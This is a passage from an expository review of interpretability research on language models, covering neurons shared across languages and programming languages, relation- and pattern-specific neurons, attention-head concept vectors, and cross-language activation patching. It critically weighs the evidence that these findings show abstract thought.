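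Newer generations of models had higher shared-neuron ratios and scored higher on two translated tests, MMMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and MGSM (school maths problems). Within groups of similarly sized models from the same series, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the ratio and multilingual ability averaged 0.92.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Going by the list of models, each such group has at most four members, and with three points and no real relationship, a correlation of 0.92 or more turns up about one time in eight. Chance is unlikely to produce this in several groups at once, but almost anything that changed steadily from one generation to the next would correlate with ability.

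The ratio is also very sensitive to how easily neurons pass the threshold. If each relevant neuron has an 80 per cent chance of passing in any one language, independently of the other languages, then 26 per cent (0.8⁶) pass in all six and count as shared, while 54 per cent pass in French but not in all six, for a ratio of about 0.5. If the chance of passing rises to 95 per cent, the figures become 74 and 21 per cent, and the ratio rises to 3.4. So if the neurons of newer models write larger vectors relative to σ, the ratio could increase sevenfold without any neuron taking on a new function.

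When Chen and colleagues switched off random neurons, equal in number to the shared or exclusive ones, perplexity hardly changed. Switching off either the shared or the exclusive neurons raised it sharply. In older models, such as the Qwen1.5 series and the first LLaMA, the two sets did comparable damage, with scores of around 1 (an average importance of about 1.7). In recent models, such as the Qwen2.5 series, losing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than losing the exclusive ones, in all six languages. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons of recent models have become "language-agnostic" and may operate in "a conceptual space that abstracts away from surface-level linguistic variations".

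Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with a different method in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. While fine-tuning models on English, Chinese and French, they ranked each parameter by its value times its gradient, which estimates how much the model's error depends on it. When they zeroed the top 1 per cent of the parameters that mattered in all three languages, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Zeroing parameters that mattered mainly for one language did milder and more selective damage.

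Cui and colleagues also used the models to predict brain activity in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Removing the shared core reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60 per cent. When the researchers instead removed the parameters for one language, predictions got worse mainly for native speakers of that language. These models seem to have a small part that every language depends on and other parts that serve some languages more than others.

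### Training only some of the neurons

Chen and colleagues also tested their account by training selected neurons. They continued training three Llama models, with low, middle and high language-agnostic scores, on 100,000 ordinary documents per language, none chosen for reasoning. In each run they changed only the shared neurons, only the exclusive ones or an equal number of random ones. They predicted that a weak model would gain from training either set and a middling model mostly from training its shared neurons. In a strong model the shared neurons should already be well trained, so only the exclusive ones would have much room to improve.

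The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, over Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili.

| Model | MGSM, shared | MGSM, exclusive | MGSM, random | MMMLU, shared | MMMLU, exclusive | MMMLU, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (low score) | +3.1 | +4.2 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (middle) | +5.7 | +3.6 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (high) | +0.3 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +1.7 | −0.5 |

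(The published average for random neurons in the smallest model is +1.0, because one gain of 0.4 has a minus sign. The scores themselves give +1.2.)

The maths results fit the prediction, and the 8B model's near-zero gain from its shared neurons is the most interesting result. But each level has only one model, and the three models differ in size as well as score. MGSM has 250 questions per language, so a difference of about a point between averages means little.

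Some of the gains also do not depend on which neurons were trained. In the 3B model, training the shared neurons raised the German maths score by 9.2 points, compared with 8.4 for the exclusive neurons and 6.0 for random ones. In the 1B model, the Swahili score rose by 3.6 points whether the shared neurons or random ones were trained.

Chen and colleagues infer that the training mainly improved the models' thinking, because scores rose more in maths than in general knowledge. This is also hard to reconcile with the 8B model, where the improvement came from the exclusive neurons, because they attribute thinking to the shared ones. They could answer that better exclusive neurons help the model to understand a question in Thai and write out the answer. That is plausible, but then the rise in the maths score shows better language processing rather than better thinking.

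### Why shared neurons might do more damage

The case for abstract thought depends on comparing shared neurons with exclusive ones, but the two groups were selected by different criteria. Chen and colleagues argue that the criteria were the same, so the groups should matter equally if they have similar roles, and that a large gap therefore points to a special role for the shared neurons. But a shared neuron had to pass the threshold in six languages, whereas an exclusive French neuron had to pass in French and fail in at least one other. Neurons with large effects are more likely to pass six times, so the shared set will contain more of them by selection alone.

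Another invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of the candidate neurons are strong, with a 90 per cent chance of passing in each language, and half are weak, with a 50 per cent chance. Removing a strong neuron does 10 units of damage and removing a weak one does 1. The chance of passing in all six languages is 53 per cent for a strong neuron and under 2 per cent for a weak one, so 97 per cent of the shared neurons are strong, compared with 43 per cent of the exclusive French ones. The average damage is 9.7 units for a shared neuron and 4.9 for an exclusive one. Importance is therefore about 2, although no neuron in this example is involved in abstraction.

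Using raw perplexity widens the gap further. Perplexity grows exponentially with the model's average error, so serious damage produces very large numbers. In the invented French example above, losing the shared neurons multiplied perplexity by 61 and losing the exclusive ones multiplied it by 5. On a logarithmic scale, which Qin and colleagues use to define their critical neurons, the damage is 4.1 for the shared neurons and 1.6 for the exclusive ones, and the importance per neuron drops from 10 to 1.7.

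When perplexity is extremely high, a further increase no longer means that the model has lost more. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 150,000. Cui and colleagues measured 3.8 million, so the damaged model did worse than uniform guessing and must have given high probabilities to wrong tokens.

A few critical neurons could account for the whole result. Qin and colleagues found that a model's critical neurons are the same for any text of more than ten tokens, so they would very likely be in the shared set. If three of the 3,000 shared neurons in the invented model caused 594 of the 600 points of damage in French, the other 2,997 would account for only 0.002 each, a tenth of the figure for an exclusive neuron. Averaging the damage over all 3,000 neurons would hide this difference.

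*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares three researchers with the abstract-thought paper, shows how much a model can depend on very few neurons. The team gave models four prompts, on general knowledge, maths, programming and maths in Chinese, and ranked the neurons that were highly active on all of them. They then zeroed more and more of these until the model failed. In Llama-3.1-8B, this "keystone" set contained only 30 of the model's 1.2 million neurons (again, rows or columns of matrices). Without them the model scored zero on tests of all four abilities, while removing 30 random neurons made little difference. A shared set of 0.3 per cent would have about 3,700 neurons in this model, so it could easily include all 30. One could test how much they contribute by taking them out of the shared set and computing the score again.

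Keystone neurons must contribute something that changes from token to token, unlike the constant scaling unit in the earlier toy model. Ji and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with their average over a response, or with their value at its first token, and the model still scored zero on everything. This test used the version of the model trained to follow instructions. The neurons' contribution is unlikely to be any particular concept, because general knowledge, maths and programming all depend on it.

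These general functions may include handling the languages themselves. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move a model's internal states between regions for particular languages and a region of shared meaning. Some of these neurons work for many languages, so they would look shared even though they convert states rather than store meaning. The shared core that Cui and colleagues removed also seems to help keep languages apart. Removing it lowered the separation score for clusters of English, Chinese and French text in the last layer from 0.43 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 means the clusters overlap and 1 means they are cleanly separated. This drop would be surprising if the core held only language-free concepts. However, general damage to the model could also have scrambled the clusters, since even sentence length became harder to read from the model's states.

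Chen and colleagues chose the neurons and measured the damage on the same kind of web text, which could favour neurons that matter only for such text. This problem seems minor, because at least the most important neurons do not depend much on the choice of text. When Ji and colleagues repeated their search with five sets of entirely different prompts, the keystone sets overlapped by between 74 and 97 per cent on average, depending on the model.

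The older models provide the best reply to the selection objection. Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to all 20 models, so selection should have inflated the scores of old and new models alike. But disabling shared neurons and disabling exclusive neurons did about equal damage in the Qwen1.5 models, while in Qwen2.5 the damage differed by orders of magnitude. An artefact that doubles the importance can't explain that difference, so something did change between the generations.

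The change between generations may still have little to do with thought. Newer models might depend more heavily on a few critical neurons, and the size of the rise in perplexity does not reliably measure even that. Ji and colleagues removed the keystone neurons from Qwen2.5-7B and from its instruction-tuned version. Both models then scored zero on every test, but perplexity on web text rose from about 12 to 115 in the first and to 18,824 in the second. Since two such closely related models can differ by a factor of about 160 after losing the same abilities, a similar difference between generations is weak evidence that the shared neurons have acquired a new kind of function.

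Perplexity also measures prediction, and a model can still predict text fairly well after losing the ability to solve problems. Removing Qwen3-8B's 126 keystone neurons raised its perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, but its scores on all four tests fell to zero, from between 67 and 94 per cent. Guessing on a multiple-choice test would give about 25 per cent, so the model presumably stopped giving answers in a usable form, and its knowledge may have been intact. To test directly whether shared neurons support reasoning, researchers would need to switch them off, give the model problems that need different kinds of inference, and show that the failures go beyond a general inability to answer.

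### Do language neurons help with transfer?

If neurons specific to Urdu give a model its ability in Urdu, adjusting them might help the model do in Urdu what it has learned to do in English. Mondal and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. They trained the models on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers questions about a passage. During the tests, they fixed the target language's neurons at an average, high, low or zero value.

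This barely helped on XNLI. With neurons chosen by Tang's method, the best setting raised Llama's Urdu score from 70.0 to 70.4 per cent, and every setting made Vietnamese worse. Training only the language-specific neurons did not help either, and random neurons gave similar results.

The effects on XQuAD were larger but erratic. Fixing Llama's Chinese neurons at their average cut the share of exactly correct answers from 56 to 10 per cent. When Mondal and colleagues instead chose neurons by how often their activation is unusually high, the same intervention raised the share to 61 per cent. The two methods picked largely different neurons, so it is hard to speak of a model's "Chinese neurons" without saying how one found them.

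Mondal and colleagues also report that zeroing the language neurons raised perplexity without a matching loss in task performance. This holds for Llama on XNLI, where no score fell by more than 1.5 points with Tang's method. But on XQuAD, zeroing the neurons found by Tang's method reduced exact answers from 56 to 33 per cent in Chinese and from 38 to 23 per cent in Hindi. One likely reason for the difference is that XNLI only requires choosing among three labels, while XQuAD requires an answer in the right words. The neurons would then matter more for producing a language than for inference. This would fit Chen and colleagues' view, although it does not show that the shared neurons carry out the inference.

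Language-specific neurons may still have been the wrong ones to adjust. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns* starts from their failure and explores whether the overlap between languages can serve as a bridge for languages with little training data. In the experiment with selected neurons described above, training the shared ones gave the largest gain in maths for the 3B model and almost none for the 8B model, so any such benefit probably varies a good deal between models.

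### Neurons shared between programming languages

Programming languages allow a stricter test of performance, because researchers can run the code a model has written and see whether it works. Many of them also share keywords, such as "for" and "while", which creates superficial overlap. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 programming languages and English in two Llama-based models. Neurons exclusive to one programming language tended to be in the top layers. Languages that closely resembled several others tended to have more keywords, and finding neurons specific to these languages was not feasible.

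Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, first tried Tang's method on five programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B, but it worked badly. Switching off the neurons it picked out for Java slightly improved the model's Java, from 49.4 to 51.5 per cent of problems solved. They got much better results by ranking neurons by the size of the activation times the size of its gradient, which takes account of a neuron's influence on the error as well as its activity. Switching off the 315 neurons this method picked out for the language Go cut the success rate in Go from 34.8 to 4.3 per cent and hardly reduced it in Python.

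Yin and colleagues also found about 12,000 neurons that mattered in all five languages. With these switched off, the model solved no problems in any language. They take this as confirmation that the neurons encode universal programming constructs, but that is doubtful because switching off an equal number of random neurons already reduced success by 54 to 77 per cent. The keystone neurons are another reason for doubt, since a Llama model that loses 30 of them can't program or do anything else it was tested on. Asking Yin and colleagues' model ordinary questions in English with the 12,000 neurons switched off would help to show whether it had lost programming in particular.

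In Llama, switching off the Python neurons reduced success in JavaScript by 78 per cent. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model specialised in code, it reduced success in JavaScript by only about 1 per cent, although success in Python fell by 43 per cent. The two languages are equally similar in both cases, so an overlap between their neurons in one model must depend on how that model learned them, not just on what they have in common.

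## Neurons for a pattern of relations, apart from its topic

A model that uses the same neurons for French and Chinese may still use different neurons for each topic. Researchers have therefore looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of what it connects. The easiest relations to test are those in encyclopedia facts, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. A model could store the fact that Jensen Huang is Nvidia's chief executive separately from the facts about every other company, or it could use some of the same neurons for the chief executive of any company.

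### Factual relations

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for relation-specific neurons in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They chose 12 relations for which they had more than 300 facts each, including a company's chief executive, a person's mother and a star's constellation. They then turned each fact into a short question.

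To score a neuron for one relation, they mixed questions about that relation with four times as many questions about others, and ranked them all by the neuron's average activation, highest first. The score is the ranking's average precision, which is calculated by taking the share of questions about the relation among those ranked so far, each time one appears, and averaging these shares. For example, if the only two questions about chief executives rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. A neuron whose activation was unrelated to the relation would score about 0.2.

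Liu and colleagues zeroed the 3,000 neurons that scored highest for a relation, about 0.4 per cent of the neurons in the 7B model. (They count every column of the feed-forward block's three weight matrices as a neuron.) They then asked the model 50 questions about companies, people or stars that had not come up in the search for these neurons. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The search used only English questions, but accuracy also fell in nearly all of the five other languages tested.

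The old and new questions have more in common than the relation, which weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that these neurons must deal with the relation itself. The questions also share their wording, since the same template produced them, and every question about a chief executive names a company and calls for a person. A neuron that detects companies could therefore pass the test. The translated questions make it unlikely that the neurons detect only English words. As for companies, a separate search for neurons tied to kinds of thing found a clear overlap between "company" and "chief executive", but most of the neurons it found were tied to either a relation or a kind of thing, not both.

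The name "relation-specific" still overstates how specific these neurons are. Of the 3,000 neurons for "mother", 2,053 were also among those for "father", although the two sets of questions had many people in common. Zeroing the neurons for the sport someone plays made answers about the player's position less accurate, presumably because the model has to identify the sport first. Zeroing the neurons for constellations made answers about which continent a landmark is on less accurate. Zeroing one relation's neurons sometimes improved answers about another.

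The relations also differ in how many neurons they depend on. Switching off only 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80 to 50 per cent, but the 7B model could still name about 20 per cent of people's occupations with 50,000 switched off. Much of the lost accuracy came from the combined effect of neurons. The 7B model could answer 103 of the questions with 1,000 neurons switched off but not with 3,000. When Liu and colleagues switched off only the additional 2,000, it failed on just 25 of those 103.

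Neurons for chief executives apply to many companies, but they don't have to apply to any subject other than business. Tipping points can occur in lakes, markets or parliaments, so they are a better test of whether a model separates a relation from its topic.

### Tipping points with and without the topic

*How Language Models Make Analogies* (Nordfors, 2026) tests patterns of this kind, which systems scientists call archetypes. An earlier paper, *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), sets a strict standard for an archetype, which is that a single passage must stay true, sentence by sentence, when someone fills its blanks with terms from very different fields. In one such passage, the blank for "memory" can stand for a climber's knowledge of a route, a professional's experience or the way an ant keeps track of its path.

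The silencing experiments tested Qwen3.8-27B on four patterns, which were the tipping point, winner takes all, spontaneous synchronization, and precommitment, in which someone restricts their own later choices. For each pattern and topic, Nordfors had a map that gave every neuron a weight. Nordfors built a set from each map by adding the neurons with the largest contributions in each layer until they accounted for about half of the map's weight. The sets contained between 40,000 and 53,000 of the model's 1.1 million neurons, or 4 to 5 per cent. Nordfors zeroed every neuron in a set, gave the model a text and asked it to name the pattern and the topic.

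One text describes a research grant system that supports a steady number of scientists until the share of successful applications reaches a critical level. Many researchers then leave, perhaps suddenly, and the system stabilizes with a different workforce. A surge in applications can be a sign that the critical level is near, and temporary funding can reduce the effects.

With all its neurons on, Qwen labeled the pattern a tipping point and the topic science policy. With the tipping-point neurons off, it still labeled the topic science policy, but it labeled the pattern "the J-curve effect". In its explanation, high funding first attracts researchers, and then success rates fall until many have to leave. The text doesn't mention an influx of researchers, and the explanation leaves out the text's main point, the critical level.

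Nordfors also tried the reverse on two texts, one of which describes the collapse of an ecosystem. With the tipping-point neurons off, Qwen called this text "ecological nonsense", so it recognised the field but missed the pattern. With the ecology neurons off, it found the tipping point but placed the text in biophysics, and suggested that "species" and "ecologists" were "analogies or corruptions" for particles and physicists. This is a double dissociation, so it cannot be explained by one of the two, field or pattern, being harder to recognise.

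Nordfors thinks a model also learns which patterns usually go with which fields, and that a text cut off from its own topic ends up on the pattern's usual topic. This may explain the choice of biophysics.

### What the model lost

Twelve more texts test the pattern neurons alone. The table gives the names that Qwen used before and after Nordfors zeroed them.

| Pattern zeroed | Subject of the text | Pattern, before → after | Topic, before → after |
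|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping point | Data packets | Bifurcation → Markov chain | Queueing theory → computer networking |
| Tipping point | Cell division | Bifurcation → feedback loop | Cell cycle regulation (same) |
| Tipping point | Research grants | Tipping point → J-curve effect | Science policy (same) |
| Winner takes all | Plankton | Competitive exclusion → tragedy of the commons | Plankton ecology → limnology |
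| Winner takes all | Preprint servers | Network effects → self-feeding loop | Scholarly communication (same) |
| Winner takes all | Internet protocols | Network effects and path dependence → evolutionary game theory | Networking and protocol evolution → internet protocol evolution |
| Synchronization | Predators and prey | Coupled oscillators → feedback and homeostasis | Mathematical biology → mathematical ecology |
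| Synchronization | Waves of democracy (in Chinese) | Kuramoto model → percolation transition | Comparative politics (same) |
| Synchronization | Rival laboratories (in Japanese) | Synchronization → Red Queen | Sociology of science (same) |
| Precommitment | Telescope time | Precommitment → double-blind review | Astronomy (same) |
| Precommitment | A pledge against taxes | Commitment device → performative speech act | Political economy → political communication |
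| Precommitment | Cell death | Precommitment → hysteresis | Cell biology (same) |

The topic stayed the same in seven cases and moved to a neighbouring field in the other five. Zeroing the same number of random neurons did not change the model's answer about the topic or the pattern for any text. In a more informative control on the ten English texts, Nordfors zeroed the neurons for a different pattern, and the model still found the right pattern.

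It is harder to tell how much of the pattern disappears, because the model gives only a name and a sentence of explanation. In some cases the loss seems real. With the neurons off, the model describes the predators and prey, whose numbers rise and fall in step, as a system kept stable by small corrections, and leaves out the shared rhythm. For the telescope committee, which hides applicants' names from itself to avoid favouring famous ones, the model names the specific procedure, double-blind review, and no longer the general strategy behind it.

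Other cases are less convincing. The intact model had used "network effects" for a self-reinforcing cycle, and the text on preprint servers already contains the phrase "self-feeding loop", so the model may have lost little more than the usual term. In the Chinese text, countries change their political systems in step once their influence on each other is strong enough. The intact model's answer was the Kuramoto model, a standard mathematical account of how oscillators synchronize. The percolation transition that replaced it has no oscillators, but it still has scattered parts that join into a whole at a critical strength, so much of the relational structure seems to have survived.

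The label on a set may also be too precise. Qwen never used the phrase "winner takes all" for the three texts on that pattern, even with all its neurons on. The plankton species wins because it needs less phosphorus than its rivals, while the preprint server wins because readers attract more readers. If the same neurons matter for both, they may have more to do with the outcome, one competitor dominating, than with how it happens.

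### A proof of existence and a blunt mask

Nordfors wrote the texts for this test and chose the cases shown from a larger set, selecting those where zeroing a pattern's neurons removed the pattern from the answer but left the topic in place. Nordfors reports that zeroing the neurons removed the pattern on most of the texts, but left the topic in place less often.

Selecting examples this way can make unrelated effects look like a clean separation. As an invented example, suppose that zeroing a set of neurons changes the pattern in 70 per cent of texts and the topic in 60 per cent, and that the two changes are independent. The pattern would then change while the topic stayed the same in 28 per cent of texts (0.7 × 0.4). A paper could show a dozen of these texts, and readers could not distinguish them from the results of a real separation. To tell the difference, readers need the counts for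 all the texts, with both pattern neurons and topic neurons tested on each.

Nordfors replies that the paper shows that the effect exists and does not try to measure how often or how strongly it occurs. The method is also deliberately imprecise. Zeroing a set of neurons removes only about half of the pattern's weight, and it also removes part of the weight of other patterns and topics, because most neurons contribute to many of them. Nordfors therefore attributes the loss of a topic to the mask, and takes a pattern's survival as a sign that the mask was too weak, not as evidence against the pattern.

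These descriptions of the tool are fair, but together they mean that no failure can be evidence against the theory. Successes are therefore weak evidence unless we know how many failures there were. The control with another pattern's neurons helps, because unrelated damage would not usually leave the right pattern intact on ten texts. It supports the claim that different patterns depend on partly different neurons, but gives less support to the claim that patterns are separate from topics, because it concerns only the named pattern.

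The sets are also large enough that switching them off could damage other abilities. In Llama 2, Liu and colleagues found that the model began to do worse on other relations once they had switched off between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons, or 0.4 to 1.2 per cent of those in the feed-forward blocks. Nordfors zeroes 4 to 5 per cent, though in a different model and with a different definition of a neuron. Qwen still writes fluently afterwards, so its general language ability seems intact. But the description "ecological nonsense" suggests that the text is not coherent, which does not fit the explanation that a model without one pattern will settle on a neighbouring one. The model may have become worse at following how the sentences connect.

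Nordfors released the sets, so anyone can repeat the silencing, but did not publish the method that produced the maps. The missing method matters because the neurons could be responding to typical phrases. The three tipping-point texts in the table all mention a critical or trigger level. The Chinese and Japanese texts show that the synchronization neurons do not depend on English words in the text, although Nordfors asked the questions in English. But both texts contain their own language's term for a critical strength. A useful control would be a text that mentions many critical levels but describes no tipping point, such as a safety manual listing the pressure limits of various pipes.

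### Languages outside, patterns in the middle

Nordfors also mapped 30 models from 11 makers, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Neurons sensitive to particular languages are concentrated in the first and last layers, those sensitive to topics lie further in, and those sensitive to patterns are in the middle. The relation neurons in Llama 2 were also mostly in the middle layers. In Nordfors's maps, language makes up only 1 to 2 per cent of the patterns, and translations of a text activate the same pattern.

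The Gemma 4 models, which take images and audio into their language layers, are an exception, with the whole arrangement compressed into the first few layers. In training snapshots of OLMo-2 7B, the language bands appeared first, and the bands for topics and patterns followed within the first few per cent of training.

An arrangement that recurs in models from so many makers is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, Nordfors tested the effect of silencing neurons only in Qwen3.8-27B. For the other 29 models, the maps show where neurons are sensitive to a pattern, but not whether the models use those neurons to recognise it.

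### Vectors from attention heads

Attention heads can also carry a relation. If a prompt gives the pairs hot–cold and big–small and then the word "clean", a model will answer "dirty". To find the heads responsible, researchers change the examples, for instance to house–cold and eagle–small, so the pairs no longer share a relation. They then replace one head's output with its average output from runs with good examples. If "dirty" becomes more probable, that head carries something the model needs for the task. The sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads is called a function vector. Adding the antonym vector while a model reads only "fast:" can make it continue with "slow".

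Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* that function vectors change with the format of the question. In Llama 3.1, the vectors for opposites and for categories (table–furniture) were clearly different when the model had to supply the answer itself. When it had to choose from four answers, the vectors for the two relations looked alike, and neither looked much like the vector for the same relation in the first format. A function vector therefore mixes the relation with the kind of answer required.

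They then reranked the heads by comparing each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and measuring how strongly similar outputs went with a shared relation, regardless of format. They called the sum of the top three heads' outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

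This worked for opposites and categories but not for "previous" and "next". Some of the prompts for "previous" and "next" used familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and others asked for the letter or word before or after a star in a row of symbols. No head scored above 0.16 for these relations, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for the verbal ones. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, still correctly answered 98 per cent of the list questions and 62 per cent of the row questions. It evidently had some way of finding the next item, but not one that looked the same in different settings.

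Opiełka and colleagues connect this with failures on letter strings. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj". The model solved 35 per cent of such problems with the normal alphabet, 10 per cent with a slightly shuffled one and none with heavily shuffled ones. The prompt included the alphabet, so a model with a reusable idea of "next" should be able to follow the new order. But there were only 20 problems per alphabet, each with a single example. The model also failed most of the problems with the normal alphabet, so the missing abstraction can't be the only cause of its failures. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also miss a representation of "next" that is not a simple direction.

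In their follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) distinguish representing a relation from producing the answer. They tested seven relations, which did not include "previous" or "next", in four Llama and Qwen models. In each model, they compared the 20 heads with the greatest effect on the answer with the 20 whose outputs were most alike across formats. No model had more than four heads on both lists, and one had none.

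In one example, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed pairs of opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The table shows which continuation's probability rose most when they added a vector for opposites, and by how many percentage points.

| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
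|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | Start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

A multiple-choice answer starts with the bracket. The concept vector produced the same English word each time, so it represents the relation with much less information about the format. But concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from matching prompts, and they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the attention heads used to build concept vectors may recognise the relation while other heads carry it out, or may be a backup circuit that the model does not normally use.

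### Where neurons and heads disagree

The neurons in Qwen and the concept vectors in Llama both indicate that a model can represent a relation largely independently of the surface of the text. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026), which Nordfors cites, gives similar evidence that models represent relational structure separately from names. But separation from names is different from separation from topic, since a model could represent a structure separately from the names in it and still use different neurons for lakes and for parliaments.

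Independence from content can also be rather shallow. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) finds that models locate the facts stated in a prompt by the order in which they appear. A question moves the model's internal state to an "address" that is the same in different contexts, and the context supplies the fact. The address is abstract because any fact can occupy it, but it doesn't encode what the fact means.

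In Nordfors's experiments, zeroing neurons for an abstract pattern changed the model's answer, but the most abstract heads in Opiełka and colleagues' *Causality ≠ Invariance* had little influence on the answer. The tasks may explain the difference. Nordfors has the model name the pattern, so any part that represents the pattern should affect its answer. Opiełka and colleagues have the model apply a relation to a new word, which it can do with heads tied to one format.

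The failure on "previous" and "next" is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models store each general pattern once and apply it everywhere. Here too the tasks differ, because Nordfors's texts describe the pattern in words, including its critical levels and sudden changes, while Opiełka and colleagues give only examples, from which the model has to infer the relation. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yang, Campbell and colleagues, provides some evidence that models can infer relations from examples, and describes a series of three internal computations that carry out abstract reasoning. Testing the tipping-point neurons on a plain table of measurements from a lake that collapsed, with no description of what happened, would show whether they respond to the pattern itself or only to descriptions of it.

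### Are these patterns the mechanism of intelligence?

Nordfors "strongly" suggests that patterns held apart from topics are the mechanism of a language model's intelligence. Part of the argument is that training a model to predict text favours compression. A model that learned 100 patterns anew in each of 1,000 topics would need 100,000 entries, but one that learned patterns and topics separately would need only 1,100. This is a good reason to expect some separation, although a model that also learns which patterns belong with which topics needs more than 1,100 entries. The silencing experiments do not measure compression.

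Nordfors also reports that the patterns form much the same framework in 16 models from 11 families, and that the smallest models represent them as well as the largest do. On this view, larger models differ because they contain more knowledge about topics. But small models do much worse than large ones even on logic and arithmetic puzzles that require hardly any subject knowledge. If small and large models have the same patterns, neither the patterns nor knowledge of topics can explain this difference.

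In their work on attention heads, Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models may not rely mainly on their most abstract representations when they solve simple analogies. In the 2025 experiments, the concept vector sometimes encoded the correct relation even though the model answered incorrectly, so the model needed something more to use that relation.

The claim about intelligence needs evidence from problems in which the model has to use a pattern, and the next tests Nordfors lists include a measure that doesn't depend on the model naming it. Suppose a lake has turned murky because nutrients from farms passed a critical level, and the model has to predict what will happen if farmers bring nutrients back to just below that level. Many such lakes stay murky, because recovery requires a much larger reduction. If zeroing the tipping-point neurons spoiled this prediction and similar ones about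 markets and parliaments, but not predictions about synchronization, it would be good evidence that the model reasons with the pattern.

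## Moving a concept from one language's prompt into another's

A model may depend on a neuron that carries no information, like the scaling unit in the toy model. Activation patching shows more directly what an internal state carries. Researchers copy the state from one run of a model into another, as in resample ablation, but they do so to add information to the second run rather than remove it.

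In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used patching to test whether a word's meaning can be transferred between prompts in different languages without also transferring the word's original language.

### Copying a state from one prompt to another

They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt lists five words with their translations and ends with a sixth word for the model to translate. One prompt might end with the German word "Buch" and an opening quotation mark for the Italian, so the model should continue with "libro" (book). Another might end with the French word "citron" and an opening quotation mark for the Chinese, so the model should continue with "柠檬" (lemon). Each trial has four steps:

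1. Run the model on the German-to-Italian prompt and store the residual stream at the last token, the quotation mark, after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the French-to-Chinese prompt up to the same layer.
3. Overwrite the vector at the last token with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the probabilities for the next token.

Everything else in the French-to-Chinese run stays the same, including the vectors for "citron", which later layers can still use. Dumas and colleagues did this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 concepts to copy and 38 to replace. They counted every accepted translation of a word and left out pairs of words whose translations began with the same token.

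| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer | What the state brought along |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Lemon in Chinese | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 12 to 16 | Lemon in Italian | The output language |
| 17 to 31 | Book in Italian | The output language and the concept |

The Italian word for lemon is the most informative answer because it isn't the correct answer to either prompt. By layer 12, the state at the end of the German-to-Italian prompt evidently specifies Italian as the output language, but not yet the concept of a book. When that state is inserted into the other run, the later layers still have to look up the word to translate, which in that run is "citron". So the model determines the output language first and the concept a few layers later.

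The states from the first 12 layers seem to contain little more than a marker for where the translation goes. When Dumas and colleagues copied these states from prompts with the same layout but random words and languages, the model still gave the right Chinese word.

Patching shows that a single vector is enough, in combination with the rest of the run, to introduce the concept of a book when the prompt never mentions one. An ablation could have shown that the model needs the state at the last token, but not that the vector is enough to introduce the concept. The model may also have other ways of reaching the same answer.

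### Separate or entangled

These results fit two explanations. Concept and language may be separate parts of the state, so that the state for "Buch" is a sum:

state(book, German) = concept(book) + language(German)

One possibility is that the model represents concept and language as two parts at right angles to each other, so either can change while the other stays the same. To translate, the model finds the concept and then expresses it in the output language. The other possibility is that concept and language are entangled. In that case, the states for the German "Buch" and the Spanish "libro" share no part that represents the concept, and the model has to learn translation separately for each pair of languages. With ten languages, it would need to learn 90 kinds of translation, counting each direction separately, instead of ten ways of expressing a concept.

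Averaging can help to tell these explanations apart. If concept and language are separate, the average of the states for "book" in k languages is

concept(book) + (language₁ + … + languageₖ) / k

If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging its states across languages keeps the concept at full strength and blends only the language part. If the two are entangled, the average mixes unrelated states, and the model should have trouble translating it.

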